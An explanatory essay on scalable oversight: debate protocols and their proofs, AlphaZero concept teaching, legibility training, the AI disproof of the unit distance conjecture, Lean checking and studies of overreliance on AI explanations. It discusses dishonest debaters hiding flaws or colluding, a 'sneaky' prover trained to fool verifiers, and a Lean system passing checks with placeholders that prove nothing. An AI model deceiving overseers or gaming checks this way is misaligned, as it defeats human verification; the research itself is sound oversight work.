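*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Two AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which one said more that was true and useful, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

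For example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. The true total is 51,200, but Alice says 51,300. The judge has the list but no time to add it up.

1. Alice must give a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that they add up to 51,300. She says 25,000 for the first half and 26,300 for the second.
2. Bob has added up both halves himself, and he points to the second, where the true total is 26,200.
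3. Alice splits those 512 numbers into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each. Bob again points to a false one.
4. After ten rounds the disputed part has shrunk from 1,024 numbers to one. Alice is now committed to saying that the 700th number is 137. The judge looks at the list and finds 37.

Once Alice had claimed a false total, she had to give a false sum for at least one half, because two correct halves would have added up to the correct total. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false half to choose, and the last number would have matched the list. Either way, the judge does ten additions and looks up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. Doubling the list adds one round, so a list of a million numbers would take about twenty rounds.

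The judge can therefore know that a total is right without knowing much about the numbers behind it. But he has good reason to accept Alice's total only if Bob was able to find an error and wanted to. If Bob is lazy, incompetent or colluding with Alice, the judge will accept even a false total.

Irving and colleagues used the same halving method to count the prime numbers below a huge number, with the judge having to test only one number. They also proved that debate can settle any question in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues note that this result, unlike Shamir's theorem, still holds when the computation consults a black box. Irving and colleagues' proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never misapplies a fixed procedure. They call the comparison with real AIs and human judges an analogy.

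Judges may not need to understand the terms in the step they check. Irving and colleagues give an example from advanced mathematics. Suppose both debaters agree that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one such forgetful functor, and that nothing has more than one left adjoint. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that there is only one such free functor.

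They also tried debate on a toy problem where the judge, a program, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater no longer had to name a digit in advance. But the dishonest debater could not misreport a pixel, so the judge never saw false evidence, and few human judges could rely on the same protection.

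A good judge also doesn't need to read much. In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge has to read only about 23 bits, or yes-or-no facts. Twenty bits locate the disputed step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. The theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters.

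Some researchers want more from debate than this. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman said he hoped that every answer people rely on would trace back to a human who fully understood why it was correct. The theorems do not guarantee this, because someone who has checked one step in a million may have no idea why the conclusion is true.

### Flaws that neither side can find

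Bob could refute Alice's total because he could add up each half himself, but many arguments don't allow a similar check. *Debate update*, a 2020 post by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, reports on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

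Their standard example concerns prime numbers. Alice claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone has. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob knows that, but he can only guess which. If Alice splits each range he picks into ten more, his chance of guessing correctly three times in a row is one in a thousand.

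In this case, the judge could run the fast test himself, but few arguments have such a shortcut. The judge can't side with Bob whenever Bob says there is an error but can't find it, because Bob could say the same about a correct argument. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only by assuming unlimited computing power, which would let Bob find the factors.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced that assumption in 2023. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and the judge examines only the step that Bob disputes. The honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

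In one example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because she thinks its method is flawed, and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, researchers ask human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

The theorem assumes that a person with enough time could read the entire argument and tell whether it is correct, and that the debaters can accurately predict how people would judge any step. Human answers also vary, so the argument must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, meaning that a small change in the probabilities of people's answers changes the probability of the conclusion by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements the method needs grows with the square of K, so the method saves little work when K is large.

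Alice can't use her argument about the prime if she must write everything out, because she would have to include a separate check for every possible factor. But this requirement also rules out some honest arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning can be short even when the version people could judge would be far too long for it to produce.

### Prover-estimator debate

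In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to do without the full written argument. Alice, the prover, again breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains points only if she is right, and the number depends on how far off he was.

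Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. This fits his view that the number isn't prime, because he expects one of the ten to contain a factor. If Alice can't tell which one does either, she will probably pick a range without a factor, where his estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she then splits that range into ten, his estimates for the new parts will probably be off by about one point. She therefore gains very little by using a flaw she can't find herself.

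An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answer to every part she might have to defend and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and each study has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that enough are wrong to remove the majority is then at most 8%. An argument with 20 steps that must all hold is much less stable, because with the same 2% doubt about each step, its conclusion could fail up to 40% of the time.

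If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, she will lose. An honest Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice who uses an unstable argument, so the method rejects some correct answers to keep out false ones. Bob's guarantee holds only if he chooses his strategy in response to Alice's and each claim breaks into only a few parts, because his workload rises steeply with the number of parts. The original proof relied on a mistaken definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new theorem.

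### A single prover

Both kinds of debate need two AIs of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. Chen and colleagues think this may be unrealistic, so they designed interactive proofs for a single AI, but these work only under other assumptions.

One group of their protocols needs a robust conclusion, meaning one that would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of the judgements instead of all of them. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 judgements and would still hold if 1% of them were wrong. If more than 1% are wrong, a random sample of 300 will include at least one error about 95% of the time. The AI must also prove that its conclusion follows from the judgements. Another protocol needs a black box whose answers fit a simple algebraic formula. Engineers can design a database to meet this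 condition, but they can hardly make human judgement meet it.

No single-prover method can work for every computation that consults a black box. Chen and colleagues cite other researchers' proof of this. Its basic idea is that if the conclusion depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check them all. Contracts, one of Chen and colleagues' examples, may often be like this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If one clause in 10,000 is ruinous, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, whereas a rival AI that knew where it was could point to it.

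### What can rest on checking alone

These results count against the general form of the evidence reading, because people can have good grounds for accepting an answer without understanding how the AI reached it. Some trust may require only that the answer can be checked, as when software checks a mathematical proof line by line. The dog at the vet's could neither check nor understand, so we can infer little from her case about people who can do only one.

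Checking still requires some intelligibility. The judge of the 1,024 numbers has to know what a sum is, follow the last step, and understand why the rules make lying difficult. He also has to know that the total is what he needs, because a correct answer to the wrong question would pass every check.

A judge who checks one answer also learns little about whether the AI means well. Debate affects the AI's later conduct mainly as a training method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expected humans to judge debates during training and, after training, to accept an AI's answers unless its opponent objected. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that this would also require a solution to obfuscated arguments, assurance that the AI had explored enough strategies during training, and good judgements from humans. Even then, the team claimed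 to cover only low-stakes uses, where no single mistake does great harm.

Good human judgement may be the hardest of these to secure. Irving warns that if people are biased in a consistent direction, the argument for safety can fail before anyone trains a debater. Adding more judges would not correct a bias they all share. Many organisations plan to use AI for safety research, where Irving notes that people love to be optimistic about new schemes.

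Many important questions don't reduce to a small step that someone can check. For the pancreas patient, one such question is how much living without insulin matters to her. Debaters could settle how many injections she would need each day, but facts like that wouldn't answer the question. Irving and colleagues accept that someone might think debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because arguments may not move people away from mistaken moral feelings. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejected the idea that a truthful AI would solve the whole problem by letting people simply ask it what was right.

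Plans are hard to judge step by step because their steps interact. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a plan as something an AI can justify one step at a time, which suits a literature review. But an AI running a drug trial might send accurate letters, recall the right pills and move each patient to a reasonable alternative. Each step would pass inspection on its own, yet the hospitals might run out of the alternative. Bob could point out the shortage, but the judge would then have to assess how the whole plan affects the supply of medicine.

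The fact that would settle a dispute about a forecast doesn't exist yet. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Debaters can use halving to check a long simulation of the future, but only if the simulation is deterministic and everyone accepts its rules. Otherwise, they can check the evidence behind a forecast and wait to see whether it comes true. In the pancreas case, a pathologist could examine the tissue to determine whether the AI was right about the cancer, but only after the operation the patient was trying to decide about.

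## Attempts to understand AI results beyond human knowledge

Chess is a good place to test whether experts can learn something no human knew. Programs have long played it better than any person, and the result of a game shows whether an idea works. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had nevertheless formed inside its network during training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for concepts that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

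### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

In this work, a concept is a pattern in the network's internal activity that grows stronger in positions where some idea applies. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes how the researchers searched for concepts without knowing in advance which ideas they would find. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so they took positions in which it clearly preferred one continuation to another. They computed a simple pattern that was stronger along the preferred line than along the rejected one.

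They filtered the patterns for concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that did not yet play as the concept suggested and trained it on positions that showed the concept strongly. They kept the concept only if the weaker program then chose the stronger one's moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether it was new, they compared the network's activity on human games with its activity on AlphaZero's own games, and kept the concept if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better.

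The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of positions without help. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in those positions, with no explanation in words. Finally they faced new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first.

With only four grandmasters, the improvement could be due to chance. If they had learned nothing and each was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve one time in sixteen. They may also have got used to AlphaZero's general style without learning any particular concept. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare them with grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero positions that didn't share a concept.

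Schut and colleagues' first filter discarded whatever a weaker program couldn't learn, so they showed that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is within human reach but not how much. The grandmasters showed only that they could predict AlphaZero's moves. This counts as understanding by Weld and Bansal's what-if criterion, but a player can recognise the kind of position in which a sacrifice works without being able to explain why.

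Even so, the method could help with the pancreas AI. Researchers could show radiologists dozens of scans that strongly display the unfamiliar texture the AI responds to, then test them on new scans, checking their answers against tissue samples from past operations. If the radiologists learned to see the texture, they could at least notice when the AI was responding to something else.

### Training a model to be checkable

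The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what AlphaZero's positions had in common. Developers can also train a model to write for a weaker reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an early OpenAI experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. They found that models' solutions became less legible when training rewarded them only for correct answers.

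One method borrows the roles of prover and verifier from interactive proofs. A large language model writes solutions to school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to predict which solutions are correct. The large model earns its reward by convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in runs where it plays a "helpful" prover and with incorrect ones in runs where it plays a "sneaky" prover. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats.

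Over successive rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues also gave the solutions to people with limited time to check them. As training went on, these people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the prover had been trained only against a small verifier. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same training improved both explanation and deception, so a reader who didn't know which prover had written a solution could not safely trust it.

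Training the helpful prover to be legible also left it less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, so a company competing on test scores would have a reason to skip the extra training.

The experiment did not test superhuman AI. The human checkers could have solved the problems themselves with more time, and the trainers needed an answer key to know which solutions to reward. An unsolved problem has no answer key, so experts have to judge the argument itself.

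### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edge has four others at a distance of 1, but 12 at a distance of 5, because 5² equals 3² + 4² as well as 5² + 0². Dividing every coordinate by 5 turns those distances of 5 into 1.

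With bigger grids, Erdős could choose distances that occur in more and more directions, so the number of partners per point grows without limit, but extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* was large enough. Most experts believed him, although the best proven upper limit is still of order *n*^(4/3).

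In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof, with comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The paper confirms that there is a fixed ε > 0 for which arbitrarily large sets of *n* points have at least *n*^(1+ε) unit distances.

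The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. A natural extension is to use the integers of a richer number field, a system made by adding the roots of some equation to the ordinary fractions. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this looks hopeless because taking more and more points from any one fixed field gives the same bound as Erdős's.

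The model did the reverse, keeping the size of the region fixed and moving through an infinite sequence of fields of increasing degree. Theorems from the 1960s guarantee that there is such a sequence with a bound on a standard measure of the fields' complexity. The integers of each field form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and projecting part of that lattice onto the plane gives the points.

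The nine mathematicians soon improved on this. The model had relied on several prime numbers with a special property, but Sawin noticed that one was enough. It had also built its sequence from degree-three extensions, although degree-two extensions are slightly simpler. Nobody is sure why, though one line of its chain of thought mentions "nuisances" in the degree-two case. The mathematicians could ignore the question, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. Babic and colleagues' advice to judge a decision by its justification therefore fits mathematics unusually well.

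The version in *Remarks* exceeds Erdős's conjectured limit only slightly, with an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin took the method much further in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), raising ε to 0.014114 according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). Someone who could only check the proof line by line would hardly have known where to improve it.

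### Why the experts could follow it

Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to check the proof. He already knew the theory behind the sequence of fields and soon convinced himself that the argument was right. Victor Wang thought checking went smoothly because the whole argument fits into a few pages for anyone with a graduate course or two in the subject. He suspected that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer argument.

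The nine didn't all understand the proof equally well. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, said he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. He relied partly on colleagues who could follow the reasoning, and still wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

Gowers also suggested measuring how far a proof lies beyond human experts by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let them reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise Erdős's grid. When Gowers asked Sawin what else would have helped, Sawin suggested trying fields of increasing degree. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for a celebrated human proof about a related problem. Melanie Matchett Wood went further, believing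 that a group with the same expertise would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one as hard as they studied the model's.

If they are right, the result was not far beyond what people could have found. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to build a counterexample, warned that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. Either way, the case shows that experts can absorb an argument made mostly of ideas they know, but it provides little evidence about whether they could absorb an AI's proof that would need a thousand hints.

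Matchett Wood also worried about proofs that fail. Experts see the successes in the news, but she thought it would often be easier for AI to convince people it had a proof than to produce a correct one. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) offers some support for this, citing a Google DeepMind survey of Erdős's problems. Of the 200 AI solutions that reviewers had marked right or wrong, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct".

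### What a Lean proof guarantees

Mathematicians can hand part of the checking to software. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in code, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The author must mark any gap with the word "sorry", so a finished proof doesn't contain that word.

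A finished proof guarantees that the theorem, exactly as written in the code, follows from the assumptions written there, but the code may not express the theorem people had in mind. Zhang and colleagues, for example, wanted to prove that a certain infinite sum stays below a bound, but Lean's library gives the value 0 to any sum that doesn't settle on a number. Their first version of the statement would have been true even for a sum that grew without bound. Their system detected the mistake, and they added the condition that the sum must settle, which a person reading the same claim on paper would probably have taken for granted.

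Three attempts to formalize the unit distance proof in Lean show how much depends on the assumptions. Park (2026) reports in *Automation Without Understanding* that the first attempt, which used the LeanMarathon system, failed. LeanMarathon had succeeded with seven theorems from two other papers, but Lean's library lacked the number theory this proof needed, and the system filled the gap with placeholder structures that passed Lean's checks "while proving nothing".

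The second attempt, by a program called Aleph Prover, produced roughly 33,000 lines of code and reached the end of the proof, but it assumed the two deepest theorems about the sequence of fields instead of proving them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a third version, less than half as long, that assumes the same two theorems. Its makers compared both statements by hand with the published sources.

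Park says the two assumptions bring a century of human work into the proof "as trust". That trust seems well placed, since number theorists have used the theorems for decades. But it is still trust in people, and somebody had to know enough to see that the assumed statements matched the actual theorems. Lean's users, like the judge in a debate, still have to understand the claim itself.

### 722 manuscripts

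On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it thought significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

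Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that only 300 of the results had Lean versions at the time. If that figure counts manuscripts, about 42% of them had Lean versions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said about half the results came out without full verification, which roughly fits that figure. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean versions might contain errors.

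Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day, after finding a wrong sign that undermined all three, and revised 14 others. Some revisions corrected theorem statements or citations. Lean is good at catching a wrong sign in a proof, but it can't check whether an author has cited the right earlier work or stated an interesting theorem.

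Mathematicians also complained that some of the papers were hard to understand. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Other researchers told reporters that they had found nonsensical explanations and results that people had already proved. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had humans edit the write-up of one headline result, about the Riemann zeta function, for readability. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 groups.

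Mathematicians disagree about what the release is worth. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the zeta result would deserve an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The article also mentions an earlier open letter in which more than two dozen Fields medallists warned that the companies' race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the claim that the release advances the subject. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* quotes its call for "a vision of science that centres human understanding". The association was unlikely to welcome the papers, but its complaint is similar to that of the colleague who tried to read one.

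The number of available readers may be the harder limit. Nine experts worked on the unit distance proof, which was short, well written and famous enough to be worth their time. Giving each of the 372 groups the same attention would take more than 3,300 such commitments, many of them for longer and duller papers. Truong and colleagues' model of explanation predicts that for most of them, a good explanation probably exists but nobody will find it worth the search. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the results, which would make the search more worthwhile for at least a few.

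People have already begun to use the release. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026), a paper on a related question about unit distances, cites a Lean proof from OpenAI's collection. Its acknowledgements credit Anthropic's Claude with one of the observations, the write-up and the paper's own Lean proof, and OpenAI's GPT with auditing the manuscript. Follow-up work, such as Sawin's improvement of the unit distance bound, used to be fair evidence that somebody had understood a result, but it is weaker evidence when AI does much of that work.

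Lean could make papers like these easier to read as well as to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that a Lean proof records every step, so software could translate it into ordinary language at any level of detail. A reader might start with a one-page overview and expand only the steps she doubts. She would need to check the translation too, but she could compare it with the code.

### Medicine, security and policy

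Mathematicians could understand the unit distance proof because experts were available, had time to study it, and agreed on what counts as a proof. Other fields have these advantages to varying degrees.

Medicine has many experts and a respected way of settling disputes, the clinical trial. But a trial could show that the texture the pancreas AI detects predicts cancer without anyone being able to say what the texture is. The patient also has less time than the mathematicians did. The unit distance problem had been open for eighty years and could have stayed open another month, but she has to decide before her growth spreads.

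In computer security, how easily people can check an AI's advice depends on what the advice is. If an AI reports that a program has a flaw, engineers can test the claim by attacking a copy of the program. If it reports that a network is safe, no single test can confirm that, and an enemy may have planted the evidence the AI relied on. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because an agency that finds its AI's reasoning strange can't easily publish it and ask outside experts to comment.

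Policy advice is probably the furthest from mathematics. Suppose an AI advises a city to replace its housing subsidy with a building programme. Economists might follow every step and still disagree about the advice, because they make different predictions about landlords or have different priorities among tenants. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the AI's premises, but the economists are arguing about the premises. Even ten years later they might not know whether the advice had been good, because they could not observe what would have happened if the city had kept its subsidy.

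Park recommends requiring an AI doing "consequential reasoning" to state, in a form that software can check, the claims a decision depends on. He accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer the wrong question. In the heart-failure trial, for example, the AI could correctly prove that the number of dangerous liver readings had passed the limit for stopping, yet leave out the antifungal medicine. The rule would still be useful, because the committee would not have to check the arithmetic and could look for omissions instead.

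### Keeping people who can understand

Park, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, is mainly concerned with who will do that looking. He distinguishes proof, a product that machines may increasingly make, from understanding, a capacity that people have to build up over years of training. A country that stops training mathematicians will lose the people who can read its mathematics books. He compares such people to the engineers at an automated water plant, who have little to do until it fails in a way its designers didn't foresee.

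Park fears that the United States is letting this capacity decline. The government proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress kept it roughly level, but by then universities had frozen hiring and cut doctoral admissions. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. Park wants steady funding for research and training, as well as public institutions that can examine the most advanced AI systems without depending on the companies that build them.

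His best example comes from interpretability. Researchers trained a small network to do modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. They found by analyzing it that the network turned addition into rotation around a circle, using trigonometric identities that nobody had taught it. They could see this only because they already knew the mathematics, and without it they would have had the same numbers but no idea what the network was doing with them.

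Park's argument supports keeping enough experts to check and interpret what AI produces, but it doesn't show how many are needed or that pure mathematics is the best training for them. A hospital trying to understand its pancreas AI would probably learn more from a good pathologist than from a mathematician. His warning also applies only to results people could understand with the right training. If some results are beyond anyone's understanding, as Hinton expects, more mathematicians would help to show where human understanding stops but couldn't extend it indefinitely.

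Some people reply that future students could learn whatever they need from recordings and AI tutors. Park answers that nobody would attempt heart surgery after watching videos of it. A responsive tutor is better than a video, and AlphaZero's positions did teach the grandmasters something. But the grandmasters had already studied chess for most of their lives, and a beginner would have learned very little from the positions.

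## Experiments on whether explanations help people trust well

The mathematicians who worked through the unit distance proof had the training to follow it and good reason to spend time on it. Most people who receive an AI's explanation have less training and less reason to study it closely. Researchers have run many experiments on how explanations affect such people, often testing whether explanations make them trust an AI more. But explanations can increase people's trust without making it well placed, and vice versa.

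### More trust and better-placed trust

Suppose the pancreas AI gives a surgeon 100 recommendations to operate or wait, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table compares what she accepts with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she accepts, out of 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations she accepts, out of 20 | 10 (50%) | 17 (85%) |
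| All recommendations she accepts | 70 | 89 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 25 points | 5 points |

Her trust has risen, since she now accepts 89 recommendations instead of 70, but her decisions depend much less on whether a recommendation is right. The gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations would be zero if she accepted everything, and 100 points if she accepted all the right ones and none of the wrong ones.

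Counting her correct decisions would hide this. If she always does the opposite of a recommendation she rejects, she decides correctly 70 times without explanations and 75 times with them. She would score 80 by accepting every recommendation unread, so she has improved only by moving closer to accepting everything from a system that is usually right. The explanations led her to accept 12 more right recommendations and 7 more wrong ones, so they leave her patients worse off if accepting a wrong one does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

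Researchers can measure whether people trust well only by watching what they do, but many ask people how they feel instead. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) warns that people's reported trust often differs from their behaviour. It cites a preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their own judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either.

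### The average effect on trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies, chosen from 1,305 search results, and found an average correlation of 0.196 (given as 0.194 in their text) between how explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the results section. "Weak" fits their scale, on which moderate correlations start at 0.3.

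The studies' results also vary widely around the average. About 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. A designer therefore can't infer much about any particular explanation from the average.

Atf and Lewis focused on AI that doesn't generate text or images, and on trust as confidence in a system rather than as an emotional bond. They conclude that explainability alone is not enough and that developers would do better to make systems trustworthy than to try to raise trust. Their average does not measure whether trust was well placed, because the surgeon in the table would have added a positive correlation to it. They also quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who hold that interpretable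 models can produce distrust and that their benefit is to let people decide whether to trust. If that is right, a good explanation of a bad system should lower trust, and excellent explanations tested on a mixture of good and bad systems might show no average effect on trust.

### Accepting wrong advice

Later experiments tested more directly for overreliance, accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. The surgeon's overreliance rose from 50% to 85%.

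In many early experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them follow its advice raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) avoided this by choosing tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. More than 1,500 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

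On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer did not significantly change their accuracy, which was 88%. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. Explanations had the same two effects on the law questions. On the book reviews, however, they helped people somewhat even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could have spotted its mistakes unaided.

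Poor explanations were probably not the whole problem. One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases in the reviews by hand, and highlighting those raised accuracy no more than highlighting the phrases the software chose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people weren't reading explanations closely and tried to make them think first. They showed 199 participants photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The researchers called these three designs cognitive forcing.

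When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its advice chose the ingredient it picked out 64% of the time, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. Participants with no AI found the right ingredient in those meals 49% of the time, compared with 27% under forcing and 8% for those who immediately saw the advice. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference, presumably because it also led people to reject some good advice.

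When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose between these designs by asking its customers would probably pick one that encouraged overreliance. But every version with an AI included explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of the overreliance came from the explanations rather than the advice itself.

### The cost of checking

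Buçinca and colleagues thought people often treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a different account, in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain by catching a mistake. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the answer take much less effort than redoing the task.

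For example, an accountant uses an AI that fills in tax returns and gets one in five wrong. She loses 50 minutes fixing each wrong return she accepts. A check that always found the mistake would save her an average of 10 minutes per return, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. Redoing the return herself takes 30 minutes, which is too long. She will check the AI's explanation if that takes 5 minutes, but if it takes 25, she will accept the return unread. If each mistake took 200 minutes to fix, a check would save her an average of 40, and she would redo the whole return even without an explanation.

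Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route through the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small ones, which people could easily solve themselves. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes too, but did not find one. People accepted more wrong answers when they saw written directions such as "left, up, right" instead of a highlighted route. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze reduced overreliance. In the version that made errors most obvious, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it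 accepted a wrong answer. That group was very small, but the result suggests that people reject wrong advice when they can easily see that it is wrong.

These results support the cost account, but they raise doubt about the idea that people take unread explanations as a sign of competence. If people did, the written directions should have led them to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation, but the directions made no measurable difference. The competence effect may depend on how impressive an explanation looks. A fluent argument about a law question might suggest more skill than a list of turns does.

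The mazes were also an unusually favourable case, because anyone can recognise a wall and the researchers made sure that every wrong explanation crossed one. The surgeon has no such test for the pancreas AI's unfamiliar texture, however clearly the AI highlights it. An explanation can help her only if checking it is easy and can reveal the mistake. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that in many decision-support settings nobody can independently verify the advice at the moment of decision, whereas a chatbot's user can quickly look up a fact elsewhere.

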